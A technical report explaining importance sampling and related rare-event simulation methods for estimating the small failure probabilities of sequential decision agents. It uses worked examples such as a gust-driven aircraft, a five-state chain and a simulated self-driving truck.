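# Importance sampling and multilevel splitting for estimating the rare failure rates of sequential decision agents

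## What is a rare failure rate, and why do ordinary test runs struggle to measure it?

Rare-event simulation is a branch of applied statistics that estimates probabilities too small to measure by waiting for the event to happen. Engineers use it on sequential decision agents, which are systems that act step by step, with each action changing the situation the next one must handle. Examples include driving software, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and language models that run code and call other programs. A well-built agent may fail once in a hundred thousand runs, or less often. Two families of methods can still estimate such a failure rate. Importance sampling changes the probabilities of the random events around the agent so that failures happen often, then corrects the count for the change. Multilevel splitting keeps the original probabilities and restarts copies of the runs that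 have come closest to failing.

Failures this rare still matter when agents run often enough. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that if a billion people run agents continuously, a failure probability of one in a billion can still produce many failures. Whether the risk is tolerable depends on the failure rate, so someone has to estimate it before deployment.

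### The parts of a test

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated highway scene. In this scene, a car merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent under test chooses its actions. In the truck test, it is the planner, which turns perceived positions into a path for the truck. The *state* is everything the simulator needs to continue from a given moment, including positions, speeds and the contents of the planner's memory. A *disturbance* is a random input to the agent or its surroundings that the tester can set. In the truck test, it is the error added at every time step to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. In other tests, it might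 be a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step.

The *nominal model* is the probability distribution that the tester assumes disturbances follow in real operation. For the truck, it is a bell curve centred on zero that widens with distance. Along the road, its standard deviation is 1 plus 0.02 times the distance to the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues chose this curve as a requirement, the most noise that an acceptable sensor may have, rather than fitting it to a real sensor. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) instead learned a model of human drivers from recordings of highway traffic.

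A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including its states, actions and disturbances. The *failure event* is the outcome the tester has specified in advance, which for the truck is a collision. A *score function* assigns a run, or a state within it, a number that measures how close it is to failure. Warner and colleagues use the smallest distance between the truck and the nearest vehicle during the run, while O'Kelly and colleagues use the shortest time to collision. A score is harder to define when failure depends on several conditions. Two aircraft come dangerously close only if they are within, say, 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, so a useful score has to combine the two margins.

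The *failure probability* p, also called the failure rate, is the chance that a run under the nominal model ends in the specified failure. It is a probability per run, for one policy, one kind of scene and one nominal model.

### Chance as an opponent

If the policy is fixed and deterministic, only the disturbances can vary between runs from a given starting state, so whoever chooses them determines how a run ends. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, which starts from the *adversarial Markov decision process*.

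A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. The adversarial version keeps the states, but the actions are now disturbances chosen by the tester's algorithm, called the adversary. The agent under test becomes part of the environment because its policy is included in the rule for the next state. The reward measures how near the run came to failure. At each step, the adversary picks a disturbance x from state s, the policy responds to what it observes, and the simulator computes the next state.

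Every move open to this adversary has a known probability, or probability density, p(x | s) under the nominal model. Multiplying these over the steps gives the nominal probability of the whole sequence of disturbances:

p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

An adversary that draws its moves at random with these probabilities reproduces normal operation, and the fraction of its runs that fail estimates p. An adversary that plays differently will cause failures at a different frequency, but the tester can still compute how probable its moves would have been in normal operation. All methods that correct for an altered distribution depend on this calculation. If the policy makes random choices, as a language model does when it samples its next word, the tester can treat those choices as disturbances too.

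### The gust example

This report uses an example throughout that is small enough to calculate by hand. An aircraft holds a course while T = 20 gusts push it sideways, one per step. The gusts are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with positive values to the right. The agent fails if the sum of the gusts at the end of the run exceeds 4.265 × √T, or about 19.07. Only the final sum counts, so the aircraft can stray past the limit partway through and come back without failing.

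The sum of T independent standard normal variables is normal with standard deviation √T. Dividing it by √T gives a standard normal variable, which exceeds 4.265 with probability 10⁻⁵, so p = 10⁻⁵, or one run in a hundred thousand. Because the limit grows with √T, adding gusts lengthens the run without changing p. The state is the step number and the sum so far, and the running sum is a natural score function.

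### What counting costs

The obvious method, *plain Monte Carlo*, is to run the agent N times under the nominal model and divide the number of failures by N. To find the error of this estimate, suppose each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The expected score is p. The expected squared score is also p, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the variance of one run's score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N).

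For rare failures that figure means little until one compares it with p. An error of 0.001 would be excellent for a probability of one half and useless for a probability of 10⁻⁵. The *relative error* is therefore the standard deviation divided by p:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN))

The square of the relative error is the *relative variance*. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 10⁷ runs at p = 10⁻⁵ and about 10¹¹ at p = 10⁻⁹.

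Warner and colleagues report that 2,000 plain Monte Carlo runs of the truck simulator took a little over 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each. At that speed, 10⁷ runs would take 15 years on one machine, and 10¹¹ runs would take 150,000 years. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing time. Testing on real roads is even less practical. O'Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

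A major advantage of plain Monte Carlo is that, for a given failure rate, the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the length of the run, the number of disturbances or the complexity of the agent. A simulation with a thousand gusts needs no more runs than one with twenty. The method is also an *unbiased estimator*, meaning that its estimates average to the true value over many repetitions of the whole experiment. A single estimate can still be far off. In the gust example, where the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, a tester who does 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures and reporting zero. With one failure, the tester reports 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. No estimate between these two values is possible with that number of runs.

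### What a clean record shows

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when p = 3/N, and smaller when p is higher. So after N runs without a failure, the tester can use the *rule of three* to say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N.

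Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The drug safety article *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in its trial.

The truck had no collision in its 2,000 plain runs. By the rule of three, those 26 hours of runs establish only that its failure probability in that scene is below 0.15%, or one in 667. A true value of one in a thousand would most likely produce the same record as one in a billion, or a similar one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a 95% chance of seeing even one fall required over 300,000 runs.

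| Failure probability p | Clean runs needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher | Runs needed to estimate p with 10% relative error | Time for that estimate at 47 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁵ | 55 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁷ | 15 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10⁹ | 1,500 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10¹¹ | 150,000 years |

Establishing an upper bound on the failure rate takes about 1/33 as many runs as estimating the rate, but the tester can claim the bound only if every run passes. An agent whose true rate is 10⁻⁵ has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs, so the tester usually can't claim a bound of 10⁻⁵ even though it is true.

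### Finding failures and measuring their rate

Testers can try to provoke failures instead of waiting for them to occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals a tester might then have: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, or estimating the probability of failure.

*Falsification* is the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the agent fail. It is useful for debugging, since one crash may be enough to expose a flaw, but it is a poor measure of safety. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it, so an excellent driver and a bad one would both fail the test.

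Adaptive stress testing, a method from Lee and colleagues, searches for the most likely failure. An adversary learns by trial and error to choose disturbances that maximise a reward. At each step it receives the logarithm of the nominal probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end it receives a bonus if the run failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it did not. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus the best possible adversary produces the failing trajectory with the highest nominal probability. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers.

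Even if that search finds the most likely failure, it does not give the failure rate, which is the probability density integrated over all failing sequences. In the gust example, the most likely failure is twenty equal gusts of about 0.954, because equal gusts reach a given total with the smallest sum of squares, and a smaller sum of squares means a higher normal density. That sequence has a density of about 10⁻¹². With 80 gusts, the most likely failure is 80 gusts of 0.477, with a density of about 10⁻³⁶. The failure probability is 10⁻⁵ in both cases.

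Searches also tend to settle on one *failure mode*, a group of trajectories that fail in a similar way and are separated from other such groups by safe trajectories. Corso, Kim and colleagues show that adaptive stress testing does this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright. This may be acceptable for debugging, but an estimate of the failure rate that leaves out a whole mode is too low.

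An adversary's success rate does not measure the planner's failure rate, as the truck test shows. Warner and colleagues ran the same planner in the same scene under three ways of choosing the noise. Plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. A trained stress-testing adversary produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model, a generative model that they had trained to produce dangerous noise, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Their tables list all three results as failure rates, but only the Monte Carlo figure comes from the nominal model. The other two measure how good each adversary was at causing crashes, and they can change greatly with settings unrelated to the truck. When Warner and colleagues tuned the stress-testing adversary, raising its learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the collision frequency for the same truck from 96% to 3%.

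The gust example has the same problem, and one can check it by hand. If an adversary adds 0.954 to every gust, the sum centres on the failure limit and half of all runs fail; if it adds 2, practically every run fails. The failure probability under the nominal model is still 10⁻⁵ in both cases. No fixed conversion factor recovers that probability from the raw failure count, because the adversary increases the frequency of some failing runs far more than others. Each failure has to be counted with its own *importance weight*, which is the probability of its trajectory under the nominal model divided by its probability under the adversary.

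## How can runs under an adversary give an unbiased failure rate?

Importance sampling applies these weights to runs drawn from the adversary's altered distribution, called the *proposal*. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use on small probabilities back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

Write τ for a trajectory, p(τ) for its probability under the nominal model and q(τ) for its probability under the proposal. Let F(τ) be 1 if the trajectory fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability p is the sum of p(τ) over all failing trajectories, or an integral if the disturbances are continuous:

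p = Σ F(τ) p(τ) = Σ F(τ) × [p(τ)/q(τ)] × q(τ)

The last expression multiplies and divides by q(τ), which leaves the value unchanged but turns the sum into an average over trajectories drawn from the proposal. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(τ). To estimate the failure rate, the tester runs the agent N times under the proposal, adds up the weights of the failed runs, and divides by N. Safe runs add nothing to the sum but still count towards N. If the adversary makes a certain failure a thousand times more common, each occurrence has a weight of one thousandth.

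Dividing by q(τ) gives an unbiased estimate only if q(τ) is above zero for every failing trajectory that the nominal model can produce, which is called the *support condition*. The proposal may give safe trajectories zero probability, but if it gives any of these failing trajectories zero probability, the estimate averages to the probability of the remaining failures, which is too low. In the gust example, an adversary that draws only rightward gusts can cause failures easily, but about 99% of failures under the nominal model include at least one leftward gust. This adversary's estimates would therefore average about 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁵, however many runs the tester did.

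### The weight of a whole run

The probability of a complete run contains many factors that the tester has no formula for. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write them out. There is the probability of the starting state, and then, at each step, the probabilities of the disturbance, the sensor reading, the policy's action and the next state. Under the proposal the product is the same, except that q(x | s) replaces p(x | s) for the disturbance. All the other factors appear both above and below the line and cancel:

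w(τ) = p(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)/q(x_T | s_T)

The tester only has to record two numbers per step, and the simulator and the policity can remain black boxes. If the tester also alters the starting states or the policy's random choices, the product must include their ratios too. Randomness that the adversary does not control cancels out of the weight but still affects how the run ends. Corso and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows as the disturbances have less influence over the next state.

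Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, considers a random walk of 100 steps, each going one unit right or left with equal probability. The probability that it ends at least 70 units to the right, which requires 85 or more rightward steps, is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Suppose the proposal makes each step go right with probability 0.85. A rightward step then has a ratio of 0.5/0.85, or 0.59, and a leftward step 0.5/0.15, or 3.33, so a walk with exactly 85 rightward steps has a weight of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹². More than half of the walks now reach the target, and each of those adds its tiny weight to the sum. Biondini's figures imply that about 540 walks give a relative error of 10%, while plain Monte Carlo would need more than 10¹⁴.

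Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, checked the correction on a driving task where plain Monte Carlo was also feasible. In their simulated highway traffic, manoeuvres occur as often as in recorded driving, except that at critical moments one nearby vehicle draws its manoeuvre from a more dangerous distribution. Vehicles that keep to the nominal distribution contribute a ratio of 1, so only about 1.5% of the manoeuvres around the car affected the weight. One driving policy had 0.046 crashes per 400-metre test in this traffic, compared with about one in six million tests in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the rates of all five types of collision agreed with plain Monte Carlo to within the study's precision, a 90% confidence interval of about 30% either way. Reaching that precision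 took 23,200 tests with the adversarial traffic and 141 million with plain Monte Carlo.

### Adversaries that cannot be corrected for

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, says a tester must be able to draw from the proposal and compute the ratio for each draw. A deterministic adversary, such as a trained stress-testing program that always applies its best disturbance, violates the support condition. In Biondini's walk, an adversary that always steps right produces the same walk every time, so the estimate is always that walk's weight, 0.5¹⁰⁰ or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is too low by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁷. With continuous disturbances such as gusts, the ratio does not exist, because an adversary that picks one exact value has no density. The usual fix is to draw at random around the adversary's chosen disturbance and use the density of that draw.

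Other adversaries do act at random, but nobody can compute their probabilities. Examples include a person who invents dangerous traffic scenes and a search program that tries a hundred gust sequences and keeps the worst. The probability of drawing each candidate sequence may be known, but the probability that it survives the selection is different and usually unknown. Small edits cause the same problem. If the simulator clips strong gusts, or the tester discards runs that look unrealistic, the recorded probabilities no longer describe the resulting runs.

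### Where the error comes from

An unbiased estimate can still scatter too widely to be useful. Yang and colleagues split the relative variance into two terms. For a single run, with r the fraction of runs that fail under the proposal, it is

relative variance per run = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

The term (1 − r)/r is the contribution to the relative variance from runs that do not fail. It has the same form as the relative variance of plain Monte Carlo, with r in place of p. It is 99,999 when one run in a hundred thousand fails and 1 when half of them do. χ² (chi-square) measures how unevenly the adversary has amplified the failing trajectories. It equals the variance of the weights among failing runs, divided by the square of their mean.

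The split follows from calculating the mean squared score. A fraction r of runs fail, safe runs score zero, and the average score over all runs is p, so the weights of failing runs average p/r. The mean square of those weights is (1 + χ²)(p/r)². The mean squared score over all runs is r times that, or (1 + χ²)p²/r. Subtracting p² gives the variance, and dividing the variance by p² gives the formula. Both terms vanish only if every run fails with the same weight, and building such a proposal would require already knowing p.

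In the gust example, let the adversary add δ to the mean of every gust. The ratio for a single gust x is exp(−δx + δ²/2). With a = 4.265 and δ = a/√20, or 0.954, the product over twenty gusts depends only on the final sum. If z is that sum divided by √20, then

w = exp(−az + a²/2)

A run that only just fails has z = a and a weight of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A run that goes one standard deviation further has a weight 71 times smaller. To find the mean squared score, average w² over failing runs under the proposal. One factor of w turns the proposal back into the nominal model, which leaves the integral of exp(−az + a²/2) against the standard normal density from a upwards. Completing the square gives exp(a²)Φ(−2a), where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. Hence

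relative variance per run = exp(a²)Φ(−2a)/p² − 1 ≈ 4.8

The relative variance per run is 4.8, of which 1 comes from the half of the runs that stay safe and 3.8 from the spread of the weights. About 480 runs therefore give a relative error of 10%, where plain Monte Carlo needs 10⁷. At 47 seconds a run, the speed of the truck simulator, 480 runs take a little over six hours, while 10⁷ runs take 15 years.

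The same calculation for other shifts shows how the two terms trade off.

| Shift added to each gust | Runs that fail | (1 − r)/r | χ²/r | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.001% | 100,000 | 0 | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 46 | 12 | 5,800 |
| 0.954 | 50% | 1 | 3.8 | 480 |
| 1.5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 89 | 8,900 |
| 2 | over 99.99% | almost 0 | 215,000 | 21 million |

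With a shift of 2, the estimate is worse than plain Monte Carlo's. A typical run overshoots the limit so far that its weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Almost all of the failure probability comes from runs that barely cross the limit, which this adversary rarely produces.

Owen ran into the same problem with a model of a software project whose ten tasks take random times. The project takes about 18 days on average, and Owen wanted to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. Making every task four times longer on average produced many late projects, but a single run out of 10,000 had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay postpones completion. With 200,000 runs, this gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's.

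### Combining several proposals

A single shift works poorly if the agent can fail in opposite ways. Suppose the aircraft also fails when the sum of the gusts falls below −19.07, which doubles p to 2 × 10⁻⁵. An adversary that pushes right would almost never produce a leftward failure, and any it did produce would have a weight of around 7 × 10¹¹.

The tester can instead use a *mixture*, with half the runs pushed right and half pushed left. Weighting each run by its nominal probability divided by its probability under the shift that produced it is unbiased, but in practice gives the wrong answer. Each half estimates the whole failure probability from runs pushed to only one side, so both estimates are near 10⁻⁵, and so is their average.

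*Deterministic mixture weights* divide by the average over all the proposals, whichever one produced the run:

w(τ) = p(τ) / [α₁q₁(τ) + … + α_M q_M(τ)]

Here α₁ to α_M are the shares of runs given to the M proposals. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(τ) turns the weight into 1/(α₁/w₁ + … + α_M/w_M), where w_j is the run's ordinary weight against proposal j. The unknown simulator dynamics therefore cancel as before. For the aircraft with two limits, the relative variance per run is again about 4.8, and a total of 480 runs is enough to cover both limits.

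*Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (2015) gives a theorem for proposals that each supply the same number of runs: weighting each run by its probability under all the proposals never gives a higher variance than using only the proposal that generated it. Computing these weights takes more arithmetic but no extra simulation. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) states that taking a fixed number of runs from each proposal, rather than choosing a proposal at random for each run, can lower the variance and cannot raise it.

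These guarantees assume that the tester fixed the proposals before doing the runs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) applies the same weights to every round of an adaptive search and describes the result as unbiased. Owen is more cautious about such schemes. The weights of early runs depend on later proposals, which depend on how the early runs ended, so it is hard to ensure that the estimate is unbiased. A tester can avoid this problem by fixing the proposals after the search and making new runs for the final estimate.

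### Keeping some nominal runs

Hesterberg's *defensive mixture* draws a share λ of the runs from the nominal model and the rest from the other proposals. The mixture probability of any trajectory is then at least λp(τ), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. He and Owen's variance bound implies that the relative variance per run is at most 1/(λp) − 1, where p is the failure rate. In the worst case, the tester needs about 1/λ times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo.

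With gusts shifted by 3, the relative variance is about 4 × 10¹⁸. Giving a tenth of the runs to the nominal model reduces it to at most 10⁶, which is still poor. With the good shift of 0.954, the same precaution raises the number of runs needed from 480 to about 550. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with smaller values when the aim is an accurate estimate of a small probability. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture to keep the weights bounded in a method for certifying, with high confidence, how rarely a controlled system fails.

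The bound on a run's weight depends on whether the tester mixes whole runs or single steps. If the tester chooses once, at the start of a run, between the nominal model and the adversary with equal probability, the weight is at most 2. If the tester chooses again at each of twenty gusts, each ratio is at most 2, but their product is bounded only by 2²⁰, about a million. Feng and colleagues mixed at each critical moment, and it worked well. For the more cautious of their two driving policies, giving the nominal model a share of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 in the mixture required an average of 185,000, 152,000 or 114,000 tests respectively, compared with 43.9 million in ordinary traffic.

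Defensive runs can greatly increase the variance when the adversary is already very good. If a tenth of the runs came from the nominal model, a relative variance of 0.001 would rise to about 0.11, because those runs almost never fail. He and Owen recover most of the loss with *control variates*, quantities whose true average the tester knows. The probabilities under each proposal sum to 1, so the ratio of a run's probability under one proposal to its probability under the mixture has a true average of exactly 1. When the average over the sampled runs is higher or lower, the tester can use regression to correct the estimate. He and Owen prove that with the best regression coefficients, the variance is no larger than if the tester had used only the runs from the best proposal. Estimating the coefficients from the same runs adds a small bias.

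### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Some nominal models give only relative probabilities. They specify that one gust sequence is twice as likely as another, but not the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every weight then contains the same unknown factor. *Self-normalised* importance sampling removes this factor by dividing the total weight of the failing runs by the total weight of all runs, instead of by N. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as 1/N and the standard error only as 1/√N, so with many runs the bias is negligible by comparison. The support condition is stricter, because the proposal must now cover the safe trajectories as well as the failing ones.

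For rare failures, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is a bigger problem than its bias. With the gusts shifted by 0.954, self-normalising raises the relative variance per run from 4.8 to about 80 million, compared with 100,000 for plain Monte Carlo. This happens because the denominator depends on ordinary safe runs, which the shifted proposal rarely draws and which have enormous weights when it does. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the nominal model reduces the relative variance to about 16.

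Hesterberg saw the same pattern when estimating a probability of 1% from 40 draws of a normal variable. Compared with plain Monte Carlo, shifting the mean to the limit cut the mean squared error to about a thirty-sixth with the ordinary estimator but increased it by two thirds with the self-normalised one. Owen shows that even the best proposal for self-normalised sampling makes only half of its runs fail, which leaves a relative variance of about 4 per run. Hesterberg therefore recommends the ordinary estimator for small probabilities, and a tester who can compute the nominal probability of every disturbance does not need the self-normalised one.

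## What would the ideal adversary do at each step?

An importance-sampling estimate has no random error if every run fails and all runs have the same weight. An exact formula gives the moves of an adversary that achieves this. It uses the *failure value function* V(s), the probability that a run now in state s will eventually fail under the nominal model. Physicists call this function the *committor* and use it for, say, the chance that a molecule folds before it returns to its unfolded shape.

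V is 1 in a failed state and 0 in a state where the run has ended safely. Anywhere else, it is the average of V over the possible next states:

V(s) = Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′)

This holds only if the state includes everything that affects the rest of the run. In the gust example, that means the step number and the sum so far.

The ideal adversary multiplies the nominal probability of each move by the factor by which that move changes the chance of failure:

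q*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) × V(s′)/V(s)

The first equation guarantees that these probabilities sum to 1. A move that doubles the chance of failure becomes twice as likely. A move that makes failure impossible gets probability zero, so every run fails.

Each step has a weight of p/q*, or V(s)/V(s′). Over a whole run, the weights telescope, because each intermediate value appears once above the line and once below:

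w = V(s₀)/V(s₁) × V(s₁)/V(s₂) × … × V(s_{T−1})/V(s_T) = V(s₀)/V(s_T)

The run ends in failure, so V(s_T) is 1 and the weight is V(s₀), which is the failure probability p. A single run gives p exactly, which is why the formula is called the *zero-variance change of measure*.

Building the ideal adversary requires V(s₀), the unknown quantity the tester is trying to estimate. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) calls the result "somewhat useless" for this reason. The ideal adversary is still a good target, because an adversary built from a rough guess at V can come close to it, and the weights correct for the guess.

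### A chain of five states

Suppose an agent moves between states 0 and 4. From states 1, 2 and 3 it goes up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.9. It starts at 1, fails if it reaches 4, and is safe if it reaches 0. The averaging equation is V(i) = 0.1 V(i+1) + 0.9 V(i−1), which rearranges to

V(i+1) − V(i) = 9 × [V(i) − V(i−1)]

Each step up therefore adds nine times as much to the chance of failure as the step before. With V(0) = 0 and V(4) = 1, the solution is V(i) = (9^i − 1)/6560. The failure probability is V(1) = 8/6560, or about 0.00122.

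| State | V | Nominal chance of going up | Ideal adversary's chance of going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00122 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0122 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.901 |

From state 1 the adversary always goes up, because going down would end the run safely. From states 2 and 3 it sometimes goes down, because some failing runs do so under the nominal model.

On the path 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, dividing each nominal probability by the adversary's gives 0.1, 0.1099, 9.1, 0.1099 and 0.1110, whose product is 0.00122. The direct path 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 0.1 × 0.1099 × 0.1110, which is also 0.00122. The detour from 3 to 2 and back adds factors of 9.1 and 1/9.1, which cancel.

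### Adversaries that seek crashes

An adversary that maximises the number of failures would always go up in this chain. Every run would then have a weight of 0.1³, or 0.001, so repeated experiments would all give the same estimate. That estimate would be 18% too low because this adversary never produces a failure with a detour. A search for the most likely failure finds the same path.

Swapping the two probabilities, so that the agent goes up with probability 0.9, works much better. A failing run always has three more upward moves than downward ones, so its weight is (1/9)³ whichever route it takes. The estimate varies only because 11% of runs end safely. About 13 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with 82,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

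In the gust example, adding 0.954 to every gust gave a relative variance of 4.8 per run. The ideal adversary instead adjusts to the sum so far. The table shows what it does after ten of the twenty gusts, when the limit is 19.07.

| Sum after ten gusts | Chance of failure from there, V | Ideal adversary's average next gust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.96 |
| 9.54 | 0.0013 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

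If the aircraft has fallen behind, the adversary pushes hard. If it is already well past the limit, the adversary barely pushes, because most ordinary continuations will fail anyway. An adversary that only maximises failures has no reason to ease off. *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent markov chains* likens the fixed push to open-loop control, which follows a preset plan, and the adjusted push to feedback control. It concludes that the fixed push is not optimal in general, even in the limit of very rare events.

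### Conditioning and control

Because the weights telescope, the ideal adversary produces each failing trajectory with probability p(τ)/p. It therefore samples the *failure distribution*, which is the nominal distribution restricted to runs that fail. Its crashes have the same relative frequencies as crashes in normal operation.

Mathematicians call this way of conditioning a random process *Doob's h-transform*, with V as h. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for systems driven by continuous noise. Conditioning on the event leaves the size of the noise unchanged and adds a push in the direction that increases log V fastest. In the gust example, the average next gust in the table is exactly the slope of log V with respect to the sum.

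The same adversary solves a control problem. Suppose every run must fail, and the adversary pays log(q/p) for each move, where q is the probability with which it chose the move and p is the nominal probability. Its average total cost is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of its trajectories from the nominal ones, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. This cost splits into two parts:

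average cost = KL(adversary's trajectories ‖ failure distribution) − log p

The first part is never negative and is zero only for the ideal adversary, so the minimum total is −log p. In the five-state chain, using natural logarithms, the total is 6.71 for the ideal adversary and 6.91 for the one that always goes up.

Adaptive stress testing, the search for the most likely failure, also rewards the adversary with log p at each step. The control problem also subtracts log q, which penalises predictable choices and makes the adversary spread its runs over all failures in proportion to their probability instead of settling on one. *Path Integral Control and State Dependent Feedback* (2014) gives upper and lower bounds on the variance of the weights when the control is not optimal, which imply that a nearly optimal controller is also a nearly optimal sampler.

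### Learning V

For a small system, *dynamic programming* finds V by solving the averaging equation for every state, usually backwards from the end of the run. The solution includes p, so the tester doesn't need to sample. Larger systems have too many states for this method. For example, six continuous variables, each divided into 100 intervals, make 10¹² cells.

Another approach is to start many ordinary runs from one state and measure the fraction that reach the target, as *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) describes for molecules. A neural network can then learn to predict this fraction for other states. This works well close to failure, but from a state where V is 10⁻⁵ it takes as much computation as the original problem.

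Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja, in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, learn V and the adversary together, updating both after every move. When a run goes from s to s′, the estimate changes to

V(s) ← (1 − a) V(s) + a × V(s′) × p(s′ | s)/q(s′ | s)

where a is a step size between 0 and 1. The algorithm then resets the adversary's probability for that move to p(s′ | s) V(s′)/V(s), subject to a small minimum, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the five-state chain, suppose the current guesses are V(2) = 0.05 and V(3) = 0.1, the adversary goes up from state 2 half the time, and a is 0.5. After one upward move, V(2) becomes 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.035, which is closer to the true 0.0122.

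Each update uses the probability ratio of one move instead of the product of the ratios over a whole run, so it is much less noisy. Ahamed and colleagues proved that if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to V and the adversary converges to the ideal one, apart from the effect of the minimum.

A test of the method estimated the probability that 25 customers accumulate in two queues in series before the queues empty, which is 2.87 × 10⁻²⁵. With 300,000 moves per experiment, step sizes from 0.2 to 0.7 all gave this value. A step size of 0.1 learned too slowly and gave 4.15 × 10⁻²⁵. A step size that started at 0.98 and then shrank gave 2.13 × 10⁻²⁵, with a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.11 × 10⁻²⁵, which excludes the true value.

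Another scheme simulates a batch of complete runs, re-estimates V, and repeats. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (Meester, 2018) proves that for a broad class of problems the error of such schemes shrinks exponentially, because a better V makes the next batch less noisy, which improves V again. In plain Monte Carlo, halving the error always takes four times as many runs.

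Ahamed and colleagues stored V in a table with one entry per state. A network of five queues with a limit of 20 customers needed 42,505 entries, and a limit of 50 would have needed about 3.2 million, too many for their method. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply nearly the same updates to an agent under test, using a method called Accelerated Policy Evaluation. Its larger version replaces the table with a Gaussian process, a regression method that interpolates between visited states. A neural network that can represent complicated distributions chooses the disturbances.

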